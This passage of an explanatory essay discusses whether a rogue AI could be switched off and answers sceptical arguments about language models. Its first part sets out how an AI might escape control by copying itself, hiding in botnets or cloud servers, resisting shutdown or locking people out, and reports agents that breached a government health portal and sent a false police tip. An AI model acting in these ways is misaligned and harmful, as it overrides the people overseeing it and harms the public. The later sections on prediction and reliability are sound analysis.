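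A copied model also needs somewhere to run. A worm can use the spare capacity of almost any personal computer, but a 400-gigabyte model would fill five specialised AI chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, leaving no memory to run it. People therefore run such models on servers with eight or more of these chips. The servers cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, and their owners usually notice when somebody else is using them.

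This difference is relevant because it explains why worms spread so easily and why a large model would spread less easily, but it has limits. Connections inside and between data centres can be a thousand times faster than a home connection, which would cut the nine hours to about half a minute. Small models also keep getting better, so a given level of ability needs less hardware each year. A model also does not have to spread in secret if people are willing to copy it. DeepSeek published the files for R1, and anyone who downloaded them can run the model whether or not DeepSeek approves.

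Closed models, which companies run on their own or rented computers, are the opposite case. Vox's *How to kill a rogue AI* (2026) points out that Claude and ChatGPT run across several data centres, so there is no single machine to turn off. That is not much of an obstacle while the company controls every copy, because it can shut them all down with an instruction. Shutting the system down would be harder if it had put copies where the company could not find them.

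### Planning

The other large difference, which favours people who worry about AI, is that an ordinary worm does only what its makers programmed it to do. WannaCry's copies shut down when they received a response from the domain name, and could not work out that they should ignore it.

Conficker shows how planning can make harmful software harder to stop. When defenders started registering the 250 domain names the worm generated each day, its makers noticed and changed the program. An AI system with those programmers' ability to plan could respond similarly, perhaps within minutes and everywhere it was running. James Barrat, a documentary filmmaker whose warnings Shermer discusses in Skeptic, imagines an escaped AI hiding copies of itself in cloud computers and botnets. Such an AI would be as persistent as a botnet, but the police could not arrest it as they could a botnet's human operators.

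Defenders would have AI systems too. *Updated thoughts on AI risk* argues that no company has a monopoly on AI, so if the system that writes tractor software went rogue, people could probably call in another one to fix it. Smith also considers the possibility that the systems would cooperate against people, or that the rogue system would lock people out before they could bring in help. Past outbreaks are therefore a poor guide to how well either rogue systems or defenders would do, because neither the worms nor most of the tools used against them could plan.

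Under the five-step test, the off-switch argument is missing a premise, which is that the AI will stay on machines that people can identify and whose owners will be willing to turn them off. People can check this premise without first settling how dangerous AI is. As far as anyone knows, today's leading closed models do stay on identifiable machines, but models whose files the public can download do not. Whether owners would be willing to turn the machines off depends more on what people have come to need from them than on the technology.

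### Speed, spread and dependence

Officials at Britain's foreign ministry once asked Oliver Sourbut, who works on AI safety, whether people could unplug AI if it became too dangerous. *Can't we just unplug it?* sets out Sourbut's answer, which is a list of six properties that make any system hard to switch off:

- *Rapidity*: it gains influence faster than people can react.
- *Imperceptibility*: people do not notice its influence, or do not realise that it is harmful.
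- *Robustness*: it keeps working when some of its parts fail.
- *Dependence*: removing it would damage other things that people value.
- *Defence*: it can deter or fight off attempts to remove it.
- *Expansionism*: it copies itself or grows.

A system does not need all six, and a high degree of any one may be enough. Sourbut deliberately leaves aside whether an AI would want to avoid shutdown, which is the subject of Russell's answer. For example, people find it hard to close a coal-fired power station that a town relies on, even though the station has no wishes.

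Worms score highly on rapidity and expansionism, but their robustness varies more. WannaCry had a *single point of failure*, one component whose loss stops the whole system, and Conficker's makers removed theirs by adding thousands of domain names. Engineers also try to remove single points of failure from ordinary online services, so that a service keeps running when a data centre loses power. AI companies have the same commercial reason to do so, and as a result an accident is unlikely to switch off their systems, though the companies themselves still can.

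Nobody depends on a worm, so the comparison with harmful software is least useful for AI systems that people rely on. People clean up infected computers because they want to keep everything else on them. An AI system that never secretly copied itself could still be very hard to turn off if hospitals, banks or armies had come to rely on it. Sourbut expects the earliest difficulties to come from dependence, including emotional dependence on AI companions. People who love a chatbot, or believe it can suffer, would object to anyone switching it off.

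Smith's example is food. Almost every tractor and harvester in the developed world runs on software, which AI will soon write and maintain. If AI systems then disabled the machines, too few human programmers might be left to repair them. *Updated thoughts on AI risk* cites an experiment by Anthropic in which software developers who learned a new programming tool with AI assistance scored 17% lower on a quiz about it than developers who had coded by hand. The quiz covered things they had used only minutes earlier, so it shows that people learn less while an AI is helping them, not that experienced programmers forget what they know. But a generation that learned this way could struggle to take over from a system that it had switched off.

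Competition creates another kind of dependence. *Stuxnet, not Skynet* describes a scenario in which some organisations shut down an AI adviser that has begun to frighten them, then fall behind rivals that keep theirs. Governments already face a version of this problem. Hall reports in *What even is an AI kill switch?* (2026) that experts are considering what an emergency stop for AI would involve and who would decide to use it. The British government rejected calls for such a switch in September 2026. The headline objection in Hale's *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* (2026) is that superintelligent systems from the United States would overrun the country anyway. Anyone who says "we can just switch it off" has to explain who "we" are and what would persuade everyone else to do the same.

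### Emergency measures against an AI that has spread

If copies of a dangerous AI were already running all over the world, people would need a way to reach them all. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, Vermeer (2025) examines three measures the United States might be able to take alone and at short notice.

One option is to explode nuclear weapons in space, which would send electromagnetic pulses to the ground that could destroy electronics. The strongest part of each pulse covers only about 100,000 square kilometres, so it would take around 150 explosions to cover a tenth of the world's land. Even then, the effect on computers is highly uncertain. Inside a metal-clad building without windows, the field would be only about a tenth as strong, and large data centres may be among the better-protected buildings.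 The pulses might do more damage to power grids, which people would need in order to fight back. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the explosions for an attack and retaliate.

Another measure is to shut down the internet, for which Vermeer considers three methods:

- *Stop networks from finding routes to one another.* Networks continually announce which addresses they can reach. If the largest providers all withdrew their announcements, most of the internet would become unreachable. But the US government would need control of nearly all of these companies at once, and most are probably based abroad.
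- *Disable the system that translates names such as "example.com" into numerical addresses.* Twelve organisations run the 13 root servers at the top of this system, and nine of them have their headquarters in the United States. But other computers store copies of the information, so most names would go on working for about a day. An AI could also use the numerical addresses directly.
- *Cut the physical connections.* There are more than 1,000 exchange points where networks meet, and more than 600 undersea cables in service or planned. Disabling the 10 or 20 busiest exchange points and some important groups of cables could disrupt most traffic. Satellites and private cables would still carry some of it.

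All three would slow an AI's spread without removing any copies. People would then have to coordinate the removal without the internet. Institutions that disconnected during the Morris worm had the same problem on a much smaller scale.

The last measure is to release other AI programs against the rogue one. Some would act as "digital vermin", copying themselves onto as many computers as possible to use up the capacity that the rogue AI needs. Others would hunt for its copies and delete them. Defenders would be using the same persistence that makes worms so troublesome. Vermeer considers these tools speculative and warns that people might lose control of them as well.

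The paper concludes that no existing measure is likely to be reliable, and that it is much better to prevent an AI from spreading and to plan the response in advance. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar view from a related RAND exercise, whose participants thought it might be nearly impossible to respond effectively if a rogue AI was behind the widespread cyberattack in their scenario.

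These are serious reasons not to wait until an AI has spread, but they are not evidence that one will, because both studies start from scenarios in which the damage is already widespread. Vermeer also leaves out the nearest thing to an ordinary off switch, cutting the power to particular data centres, because it would not work worldwide, but suggests that such measures would probably be better than nuclear explosions where people can identify specific targets. So the RAND analysis counts against "we can always switch it off", but is compatible with Shermer's claim that people can switch it off early enough.

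### Noticing in time

Schmidt's first question was whether people would notice. Stuxnet, the worm that gives *Stuxnet, not Skynet* its title, sabotaged machines for enriching uranium at Natanz in Iran while showing the operators normal readings. Security researchers discovered it in 2010, after it had circulated for at least a year. Iran's engineers could have turned off the infected computers at any time if they had known about the worm.

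Two incidents in 2026 bear on this question for AI agents, though neither agent is known to have been hiding. In June, one of OpenAI's agents breached an Australian government portal for data from Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that the government did not learn of the breach until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". We cannot infer from the delay how long OpenAI took to notice, since a company can know about a problem for some time before it tells anyone. But the Australian government could not respond until it learned of the breach.

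In the second incident, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip in July to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders (Fortune, *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, 2026). Anthropic took two months to detect and report the tip, a delay the police called "unacceptable". The tip did little damage because it was marked as spam.

Both companies could still stop their agents. Anthropic later suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, which shows fairly directly that its switch worked. The incidents therefore support half of what Schmidt said. People could turn these systems off, but in at least one case they took two months to notice and report the problem.

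How much a delay that long matters depends on what the system does in the meantime. If it makes no copies of itself, it is as easy to turn off after 60 days as on the first day. If the number of copies doubles every week, there will be about 380 after 60 days. If it doubles every day, there will be more than a million after 20 days, provided the copies can find enough machines. At eight specialised chips each, a million copies of a large model would need eight million chips, and someone would probably notice if that many were taken.

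## "It only predicts the next word" and other arguments that would rule out brains

Sceptics can accept that AI may become very capable and still doubt that intelligence confers power, or trust that people could switch the AI off. Others doubt that AI will become so capable, because of how today's systems work. Some argue that a language model only predicts the next word, so it cannot understand anything. Another argument is that each word carries a small risk of error, so no long output can be correct. The usual reply is that a brain also sounds unpromising when described by its parts, so the same reasoning would show that people cannot think.

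### What the formula says

The probability that a language model gives to a whole text is the product of the probabilities it gives to the tokens:

P(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Each factor is the probability of one token given all the tokens before it. If a model gives the three tokens of a sentence probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, it gives the sentence a probability of 0.36.

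This is the chain rule of probability, and it holds for anything that produces text. Someone who knew a novelist well enough could in principle write down the probability of each next word in her next book, and multiplying those probabilities would give the probability of the whole book. A being that knew everything and always told the truth would also have next-token probabilities, and after a question it would give the right answer a probability close to 1.

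So the formula does not limit how good the text can be. A sceptic needs another reason to think that training on text cannot produce such good probabilities, or that good probabilities do not amount to understanding.

### The octopus on the telegraph line

Bender and Koller (2020) offer a reason of this kind in *Climbing towards NLU*. They distinguish the *form* of language, such as marks on a page or sounds in the air, from its *meaning*, which they define as a relation between forms and what speakers use them to communicate. Speakers nearly always communicate about something outside language, such as a window they want someone to open. To understand an expression is to work out what the speaker intends by it. A model trained only on text is given the expressions but never what speakers intend by them. Bender and Koller conclude that it cannot learn how the two are related, however much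 text it gets.

They illustrate this with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is very good at finding patterns, and it learns to predict B's replies to A. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

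Small talk goes well because a reply only has to fit the conversation. Then A invents a coconut catapult and sends instructions for building one. The octopus doesn't know what a coconut or a rope is, so it falls back on something B often said about similar messages: "Cool idea, great job!" A may be satisfied, but only because she supplies the meaning herself. Finally, a bear attacks A, who has a couple of sticks and asks how to make a weapon, but the octopus has no idea what she is talking about.

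Bender and Koller give two shorter examples in which the training data lacks something the test requires. In the first, engineers train a model on a huge collection of Java programs, but never show it a program running, and then ask it for a program's output. In the second, they give a model English text and a separate pile of photographs, with nothing to link the two, and ask how many dogs in a picture are jumping. Bender and Koller agree that these tests are unfair, and chose them because it is so obvious what the training data lacks.

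*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) gave the idea its name. A *stochastic parrot* is a system that strings together pieces of language according to how likely they are to combine, without any reference to meaning. Most of the paper is about the problems with building ever larger models, including the energy they use and the difficulty of knowing what is in their training text. "Stochastic parrot" has since become a slogan for the broader claim that a system built to predict words cannot do anything that takes thought.

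The slogan and the octopus argument need separate treatment because the octopus argument, unlike the slogan, assumes that the system has had only text to learn from.

### Brains predict too

Scott Alexander answers the slogan in Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, an essay of February 2026. The journalist Kelsey Piper had pointed out that developers train models in other ways besides next-token prediction. Her readers replied that these were extra layers on a machine that still basically predicts tokens. Alexander grants them that and turns to the brain. His reply amounts to this pair of arguments:

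- A language model learns by predicting the next token. So it is not really thinking.
- A brain learns by predicting what its senses will report next. So it is not really thinking.

The premise about brains comes from *predictive coding*, the theory that the brain constantly predicts sensory signals and adjusts its connections when it is wrong. A person who meets a tiger predicts the next few seconds better if they know that tigers pounce, so a brain that learns to predict ends up with knowledge about tigers. Alexander calls this a very close but not exact counterpart of what happens in a language model.

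The premise about AI models has stronger support than the premise about brains. Engineers know that they train models to predict tokens, because they wrote the training programs. Predictive coding is an influential theory about the brain, which nobody designed or fully understands, and brains also learn from pleasure and pain. But Alexander's second parallel starts from a premise that hardly anyone disputes, that evolution shaped the brain by selecting for survival and reproduction. Someone doing a sum is still thinking about the numbers, not about reproduction, and a monk can even choose to be celibate.

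In both cases the mistake is to treat the goal of a training process as a description of the thinking that the process produces. Alexander separates several levels:

| Level | People | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| What drives the design | Evolution, which favours reproduction | Companies, which want profit |
| How the system learns | Mostly by predicting sense data | Mostly by predicting tokens |
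| What it learns | A model of the world | A model of the world |
| How it stores and uses this | Strange patterns of cell activity | Strange patterns of numbers |

The third row is the one sceptics dispute, and the comparison with brains cannot establish it. That requires looking inside a model. Alexander's example is work by researchers at Anthropic on how its model Claude predicts line breaks in fixed-width text. A line break is a token, so this is literally next-token prediction. Claude tracks how many characters the line already contains, whereas a crude predictor might use how often line breaks follow the previous word. Claude represents the count as a position on a coiled curve in a six-dimensional space, and compares it with the line width by, in effect, rotating the curve.

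This shows that training on prediction can produce a procedure for counting and comparing that nobody programmed by hand, though it is evidence about only one small skill. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten similarly pointed out that the essay as a whole rejects one argument against machine intelligence and does not claim that models are as intelligent as people.

### Pianos, music boxes and lookup tables

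Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, call it the *redescription fallacy* to argue that a system cannot have some ability because its workings can be described in less impressive terms. By the same reasoning, a piano could not produce harmony because it is only hammers striking strings, and a brain could not produce thought because its activity is only cells firing.

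They accept an argument from a low-level description if it comes with evidence that a system of that description is inherently incapable of the task. A music box, for example, consists of pins on a cylinder that pluck a metal comb. This explains why it can't play other tunes on request, since the pins fix the tune. The same argument fails for a piano because its hammers and strings don't determine which notes will sound.

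The worry about language models is that they might be like the music box. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine whose makers had stored a sensible reply to every possible turn of a conversation. It would talk like a person, but most philosophers agree that it would not be intelligent, because it would only be looking up replies. Models do memorise a lot of their training text, so Millière and Buckner suggest starting with the hypothesis that a model only looks things up and testing whether experiments can refute it. They think the evidence already does, since models can also combine patterns from their training into new text.

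"It only predicts the next word" therefore needs the further premise that good enough prediction never requires the ability in question. That premise is doubtful for arithmetic, because a model that has to give a high probability to the correct answer to a sum it has never seen needs some way of working it out.

### Eyes, hands and text

A sceptic can reply that brains do more than predict, because they belong to bodies that move around, look at things and find out what happens. Bender and Koller cite research on how children learn to talk. Dutch children who chose to watch German television did not learn German from it. Babies in English-speaking homes learned to tell apart the sounds of Mandarin from short sessions with a live speaker, but not from video or audio. Toddlers learned a new word when the speaker was attending to the same object as they were, but not when the voice came from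 behind a screen.

Yann LeCun puts numbers on the difference in *Objective-Driven AI* (2024), a lecture at Harvard. A large model of the time had trained on about 10¹³ tokens, at two bytes each. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and LeCun estimates that the optic nerves carry about 20 million bytes a second:

- Model: 10¹³ × 2 = 2 × 10¹³ bytes
- Child: 16,000 × 3,600 × 20 million ≈ 1.15 × 10¹⁵ bytes

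On these figures the child has taken in more than 50 times as much data. LeCun infers that most human knowledge comes from watching the world and acting in it.

Counting bytes is a poor way to measure this. A photograph of a page takes up far more bytes than the text on it, but tells a reader little more. People blind from birth receive none of the visual data LeCun counted, yet they understand the world well. LeCun could answer that touch carries about as much data as sight, as he says elsewhere, but his argument would then rest on contact with the world rather than on data from the optic nerve. The ratio of a child's data to a model's has also shrunk. The Decoder reports that in a later debate with the physicist Adam Brown, LeCun put the child's total at about 10¹⁴ bytes, roughly what developers use to train the largest models. He made a better point there about efficiency. A small child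 learns within months that hidden objects still exist, and no robot can yet clear a dinner table as a ten-year-old can.

Bender and Koller made the difference between learning from text and learning from the world the main premise of their argument in 2020, so they didn't invent it to escape a comparison with brains. Someone who answers the octopus story with "brains only predict too" has overlooked that difference. Alexander's reply answers the slogan but not the octopus argument.

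Whether the difference is relevant depends on the ability. It explains well why the octopus could not pick out a coconut from a row of objects, but it is less clear whether it explains why the octopus could not reason about coconuts, given enough descriptions of them. Chalmers (2023), in *Do language models require sensory grounding for meaning and understanding?*, asks whether people need their senses in order to think. Thomas Aquinas held that nothing is in the mind that was not first in the senses. Two centuries earlier, the philosopher Avicenna had imagined a man created in mid-air, without any sensation, who he thought would still know that he existed. If Avicenna was right, some thinking needs no contact with the world, but knowing that one exists is very different from knowing how to fight off a bear.

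Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun* records an argument about how much a model can learn about the world from text. Fridman suggested that a model could learn about gravity from what people imply. He said that when someone knocks over a cup, a friend will joke about it, and a trillion such jokes would reveal that cups fall and mugs break. LeCun answered that people don't bother to say what everybody already knows, so what babies learn in their first months is mostly absent from text. Both claims are plausible, and people can test them by asking text-trained models about falling cups.

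Bender and Koller also said that their argument does not apply to a system that gets data connecting language to something else, such as pictures with captions. Colleagues pointed out that public Java code includes tests that state what a program should output for a given input. Bender and Koller agreed that a learner equipped to interpret such tests could conceivably learn what Java means.

That concession matters a great deal now because many models train on images as well as text, and reinforcement learning lets a model write a program, run it and receive a score for the result. A system that learns this way is no longer in the octopus's position, at least for programs, though it has had much less practice with physical objects. The octopus argument may therefore be sound for systems that learn from text alone but have little bearing on the leading systems, which also learn in other ways.

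One of Alexander's readers proposed another difference: people have motives for what they say, while a model responds only when prompted. Like the laziness of Cegłowski's roommate, this affects what a system will try to do but doesn't limit what it could do if asked.

### Small errors in long answers

LeCun's best-known argument against language models needs no theory of meaning. Suppose that each token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers. If the errors are independent and nothing later repairs them, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability

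P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

At e = 0.01, this is about 37% for 100 tokens and 0.004% for 1,000. Better models don't help much, because halving the error rate only doubles the length a model can manage with the same chance of success. In his Harvard slides, LeCun called language models that work this way "doomed" and the problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)". He was still making the argument in September 2025, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*. Brown University (2026) reported in April that he saw language models as essentially a dead end for reaching human-level intelligence. His new company, AMI Labs, has raised more than $1 billion to try a different approach.

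Nothing in the formula is specific to machines, so it also applies to a clerk who does long calculations by hand and makes a mistake in one step out of a hundred. By that formula, the clerk would get a 1,000-step calculation right about once in 23,000 attempts. But people did calculations of that length for centuries, and produced tables of logarithms and planetary positions that sailors relied on.

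They did not always succeed. In 1873 the English mathematician William Shanks published π to 707 decimal places after years of work. In the 1940s D. F. Ferguson found that every digit from the 528th onwards was wrong. Shanks had made a mistake that carried through to everything after it, as in LeCun's formula. The makers of good tables avoided this by having two people do the same work separately, or by checking that the entries changed smoothly from one to the next.

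A little arithmetic shows how much checking achieves. If the clerk checks each step, notices 99% of the mistakes and corrects them, the error rate falls from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000. The chance of getting 1,000 steps right rises from 0.004% to 90%. The decay is still exponential, so at 10,000 steps the chance is back to 37%. It stops being exponential only if the clerk can also go back and repair old mistakes. Suppose that at each step a correct calculation goes wrong with probability 0.01, and one that has gone wrong gets back on track with probability 0.1. In the long run the clerk will be on track

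0.1 ÷ (0.01 + 0.1) ≈ 91%

of the time, however long the calculation is.

Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, makes the same comparison for language models. LeCun's algebra is correct, but it assumes a constant error rate, independent errors and no way to repair them. LeCun himself told Fridman that independence was "a very strong assumption". Miranda proposes to find out whether a model working with an automatic checker behaves more like LeCun's formula or like a process that can recover.

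### Can a language model notice its own mistakes?

The parallel with the clerk fails if people can correct themselves but language models cannot. This is the best defence of LeCun's argument, and the LessWrong post *Contra LeCun on “Autoregressive LLMs are doomed”* quotes a good version of it. A model learns by imitating text that people wrote. When it makes a blunder in a chess game, such as saying a queen has been captured when it has not, it has to continue a text unlike anything in its training. It treats the blunder as true, which leads to stranger blunders. People avoid this because they learn by acting and seeing what happens, so they get plenty of practice at recovering from their own mistakes.

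This difference is relevant because it explains why errors would compound in one case but not the other. It also applied fairly well to models that had only imitated text. But reinforcement learning has models practise on their own attempts. An attempt gets a high score if the model makes a mistake, notices it and then reaches the right answer, so the training makes noticing mistakes more likely. The commenter quoted in the post thought that fixing this would take a collection of mistakes and corrections many times bigger than the internet. Scoring the model's own attempts has much of the same effect without anyone writing out the corrections.

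Even before that training became common, one commenter on the post thought a single observation refuted LeCun's argument. A model that reasons in writing before it answers sometimes reaches a wrong answer, revises it and ends with the right one. In those cases the probability of error rises and then falls, which LeCun's formula does not allow.

The argument's defender fell back on the claim that even a model that corrects its mistakes will produce text whose statistics differ slightly from those of human text, so the probability that a human would have written exactly that text shrinks exponentially with its length. This is true, but it proves too much. By the same calculation, any long novel by Jane Austen is extremely improbable as the work of Charles Dickens, and that doesn't make it a worse novel. The post's author replied that what matters is whether the steps make sense, not whether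 the model is a perfect clone.

*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) offers a more recent theorem about how the quality of generated text falls with length. One of its assumptions is that extending two texts never brings them closer together, so later tokens cannot undo an earlier error and quality can only fall. But whether later tokens can undo an error is the point in dispute. Suppose a model writes "The total is 12. No, I forgot to carry, so it is 22." If what matters is the final answer, the second sentence brings the text closer to a correct one.

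### Evidence on long tasks

Some critics of LeCun go further and say that errors hardly accumulate. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) argues that only some tokens matter much. It cites a study in which about 9% of the tokens in ordinary text depended noticeably on distant context. The rest, such as the second half of a common phrase, are easy to get right. In the paper's model, an answer succeeds if the few key tokens are right.

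By itself, this helps less than it seems. If 90 tokens in 1,000 are key tokens and each has a 1% chance of error, the whole answer is right about 40% of the time, which is much better than 0.004%. But this example also lowers the average error rate from 1% to under 0.1%. If the average stays at 1% and the errors all land on the key tokens, each key token goes wrong 11% of the time and the answer is right about 0.003% of the time, slightly worse than before. Long answers could still be reliable if the second part of the proposal is right and the number of key tokens grows more slowly than the length. A long book, for example, may depend on a limited number of big decisions. Arbuzov and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet measured all the quantities in their model on a single test.

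On tasks where every step matters, errors do accumulate. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) tested models on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The models were given the complete procedure, and the disks were labelled in a scrambled order so that the models could not rely on memorised solutions. Accuracy still fell as the number of moves grew, in a pattern that fitted a build-up of small random errors rather than a breakdown in reasoning. LeCun's formula reasonably describes a model that works through a long, repetitive task without checking anything.

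Dropping the independence assumption can even make matters worse. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) sketches what happens if earlier mistakes, left in the text, make later ones more likely. The probability of failing at step t is then roughly

q × (1 + c)ᵗ⁻¹

where q is the error rate with a clean record and c measures how much earlier errors matter. With q at 0.1% and c at 0.01, the failure rate is about 0.27% at step 100 and 2% at step 300. These values are invented, and the paper presents its formula as a rough guide that nobody has fitted to data. But it is a useful warning that "errors are not independent" is no comfort on its own. The comfort comes from correction.

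*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) examines how far error correction can go. The task was the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 2²⁰ − 1 moves, or just over a million. The researchers split the job into single moves and gave each to a fresh copy of a language model. For every move, they collected answers from several copies until one answer led by a fixed number of votes, and they discarded any response that showed signs of trouble. The system made all the moves without an error.

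Suppose that each vote is right 99% of the time, that the votes are independent and that all wrong votes agree with one another, which is the worst case. If an answer needs a lead of k votes to win, the chance that the wrong one wins is

1 ÷ (1 + 99ᵏ)

If a move needs a lead of one vote to win, the chance of choosing a wrong move is 1%, and there is almost no chance of completing a million moves without a mistake. With a lead of four, the chance of a wrong move is about 1 in 96 million, and the chance of completing the whole puzzle is about 99%. Voting does need independence between different attempts at the same move. If every copy misunderstands the rules in the same way, they will all vote for the same mistake.

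The experiment refutes the claim that a system built from language models can never carry out a very long task correctly. It is weaker evidence about ordinary work, because people had already divided the task into equal pieces, each small enough to vote on. Nobody knows how to divide work like running a company that way.

LeCun did allow for "a major redesign", and a defender could say that voting, checking and training on the model's own attempts amount to one. But systems that use these methods still produce one token after another, which is the feature LeCun blamed. Either the problem was fixable without a major redesign, or the redesign has already happened and the argument no longer applies to the systems people use.

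Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, applies the formula to LeCun's own proposal. LeCun wants AI systems to plan with a *world model*, which takes the current state of the world and a possible action and predicts the next state. To plan many actions ahead, the system applies the model repeatedly to its own predictions. If each prediction has some chance of going wrong, then by the same formula a long plan would almost certainly fail. LeCun has a good answer available. He said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that someone travelling from New York to Paris does not plan every movement in advance, but starts moving and replans on the way. The traveller can correct the plan with each look at the real world. A language model does the same when it runs a program it has written and reads the error message.

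In the same interview, LeCun also complained that a language model uses a fixed amount of computation for each token, whether the question is easy, hard or impossible, whereas people spend longer on hard problems. But a brain also does a roughly fixed amount of work per second, and people give a hard problem more thought by taking more time. A model can likewise use more tokens, and as he said himself, its total computation is proportional to the number of tokens it produces.

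### No free lunch

Two further arguments appeal to mathematics. Chollet made the first in the essay in which he doubted that intelligence brings power. He wrote that "general" intelligence does not exist and cited the *no-free-lunch theorem*, according to which no problem-solving method does better than chance when averaged over all possible problems.

For example, suppose you toss a coin three times and all eight sequences of heads and tails are equally likely. After two heads, two sequences remain, one ending in heads and one in tails. Any rule for guessing the third result will be right in exactly half of the cases, so no rule is better than another.

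The theorem covers every problem-solving method, including the human brain's. If it showed that no AI can be generally intelligent, it would also show that people are no better than octopuses at solving problems in general. Yet people have walked on the Moon, which is very unlike the places where their brains evolved. Chollet might accept the comparison, because he thinks human intelligence is specialised for being human. But then "specialised" covers physics, medicine and space travel, and an AI specialised to the same degree would be general in the ordinary sense of the word.

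Yudkowsky, in his reply for MIRI, uses coins to show where the reasoning goes wrong. If all sequences really are equally likely, then after a thousand heads in a row the chance of another head is still 50%. Nobody would bet on that basis. A more sensible gambler might follow a rule that goes back to Thomas Bayes and Pierre-Simon Laplace. After seeing M heads and N tails, the rule puts the probability of heads on the next throw at

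(M + 1) ÷ (M + N + 2)

After a thousand heads this is about 99.9%. The rule doesn't help if every sequence is equally likely, but it works well for any coin that favours either side.

Yudkowsky then ranks methods by how many kinds of pattern they can pick up. A gambler who always says "73% heads" does well only with coins that have about that bias, while Laplace's rule does well with coins of any bias. A person can also spot that a sequence repeats heads, tails, tails, where Laplace's rule would only estimate that a third of the throws are heads. Other methods could do better still by recognising patterns people miss. By the no-free-lunch theorem, all of these methods are equally good on average over every conceivable universe, but we live in one where the past is a guide to the future. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whom Yudkowsky quotes, called the theorem trivial and thought it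 was not a promising sign when someone cited it to say anything useful about the limits of AI.

The argument still supports the modest point, which Yudkowsky also accepts, that every learner makes assumptions about the world and will do badly where those assumptions are false. To derive a limit on AI from this, a sceptic would have to name a false assumption that AI systems make and people don't.

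### A proof that learning is too hard

The second mathematical argument is more careful. In 2024 the cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij and colleagues published a proof that they believe shows that creating human-like AI by machine learning is impossible in practice. They imagine an engineer in ideal conditions who can collect as many examples of human behaviour as they like, each pairing a situation with something a person might do in it. The engineer has to find a program of limited size that behaves like a person in new situations slightly more often than chance. The proof shows that any method that could always do this in a reasonable time would also solve a large family of problems that computer scientists believe are *intractable*, meaning the time needed to solve them grows hopelessly fast as they get bigger.

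The argument depends on the word "always". A problem can be intractable in general even if the cases people care about are easy. No known method can fill in every possible Sudoku grid of every size in a reasonable time, for example, but people finish the one in the newspaper on their way to work.

Later that year, the computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy published a critique based on this point. The proof depends on an unjustified assumption about the examples the engineer learns from. It shows that some conceivable patterns of behaviour would be too hard to learn, but not that human behaviour is one of them. Chollet made a similar mistake when he reasoned from all possible problems to the ones in our world.

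The central steps of the proof don't depend on the behaviour being human. If we replace "what a person would do in this situation" with "which digit a person would see in this scribble", the same steps would show that no machine can learn to read handwritten numbers. Since the 1990s, banks have used machines that learned to do this, so the proof has a gap.

Children are a harder parallel case to judge. They too learn to behave like people partly from examples, and in far less time than the proof seems to allow. Defenders of the proof can answer that hundreds of millions of years of evolution prepared children's brains. This matters because a learner with the right head start has far fewer possibilities to search through. But engineers also give AI systems a head start through their design choices, and the training text comes from people whose brains evolution had already prepared. The proof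 takes no account of which patterns a particular learning system favours, and Guerzhoy lists this as one of two obstacles to repairing it. The other is that "human-like" needs a precise definition before anyone can prove that it is out of reach.

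## What the next-word argument predicted and what later models did

Sceptics can dismiss a comparison between language models and brains because brains are so different. A comparison with earlier language models is harder to dismiss. For years people have argued that a system that learns by predicting words must fail at certain tasks, and some of those tasks are now easy for such systems. People who worry about AI use this history as a counter-parody:

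- Today's language models only predict the next word. So no such model will ever do good research.
- The language models of 2020 only predicted the next word. So no such model would ever add three and five.

The second conclusion is false, so anyone who believes the first needs a better reason for it. But the comparison is fair only if sceptics drew such conclusions from next-word prediction. Some of the statements people now quote against them described what one model got wrong at the time, and others were claims about understanding, which no test score can settle.

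### Three plus five

The clearest example is in an appendix to Bender and Koller's octopus paper. In December 2019 they tried some prompts on GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI had released that year, and printed its first five continuations of each. One prompt was "Three plus five equals". Four continuations gave the answers seven, six, ten and five, and the other was part of a story that gave no answer. Bender and Koller wrote that the problem was "beyond the current capability of GPT-2, and, we would argue, any pure LM", meaning any model that learns from text alone.

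This is a real prediction, because it covers future models and anyone can check their answers. It also follows from their theory, in which a model trained only on the form of language has no way to connect the word "three" with a number. But it had already failed when they presented their paper at a conference in July 2020. In May, OpenAI had described GPT-3, a much larger model that was also trained only to predict tokens. With a few worked examples in its prompt, GPT-3 correctly answered all the two-digit additions in OpenAI's test and about 80% of the three-digit ones. It can't have memorised most of the answers, because OpenAI searched the training text for 2,000 of the three-digit sums and found only 17.

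This did not take a new kind of model. According to *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (2023), the innovations that separate GPT-3 from its two predecessors are almost all in high-performance computing rather than language.

Bender and Koller could still deny that GPT-3 understood the sums. They would have some evidence, since GPT-3 got only about 10% of five-digit additions right, and a person who understands addition can apply the method to longer numbers. But their prediction about what a model could write was wrong.

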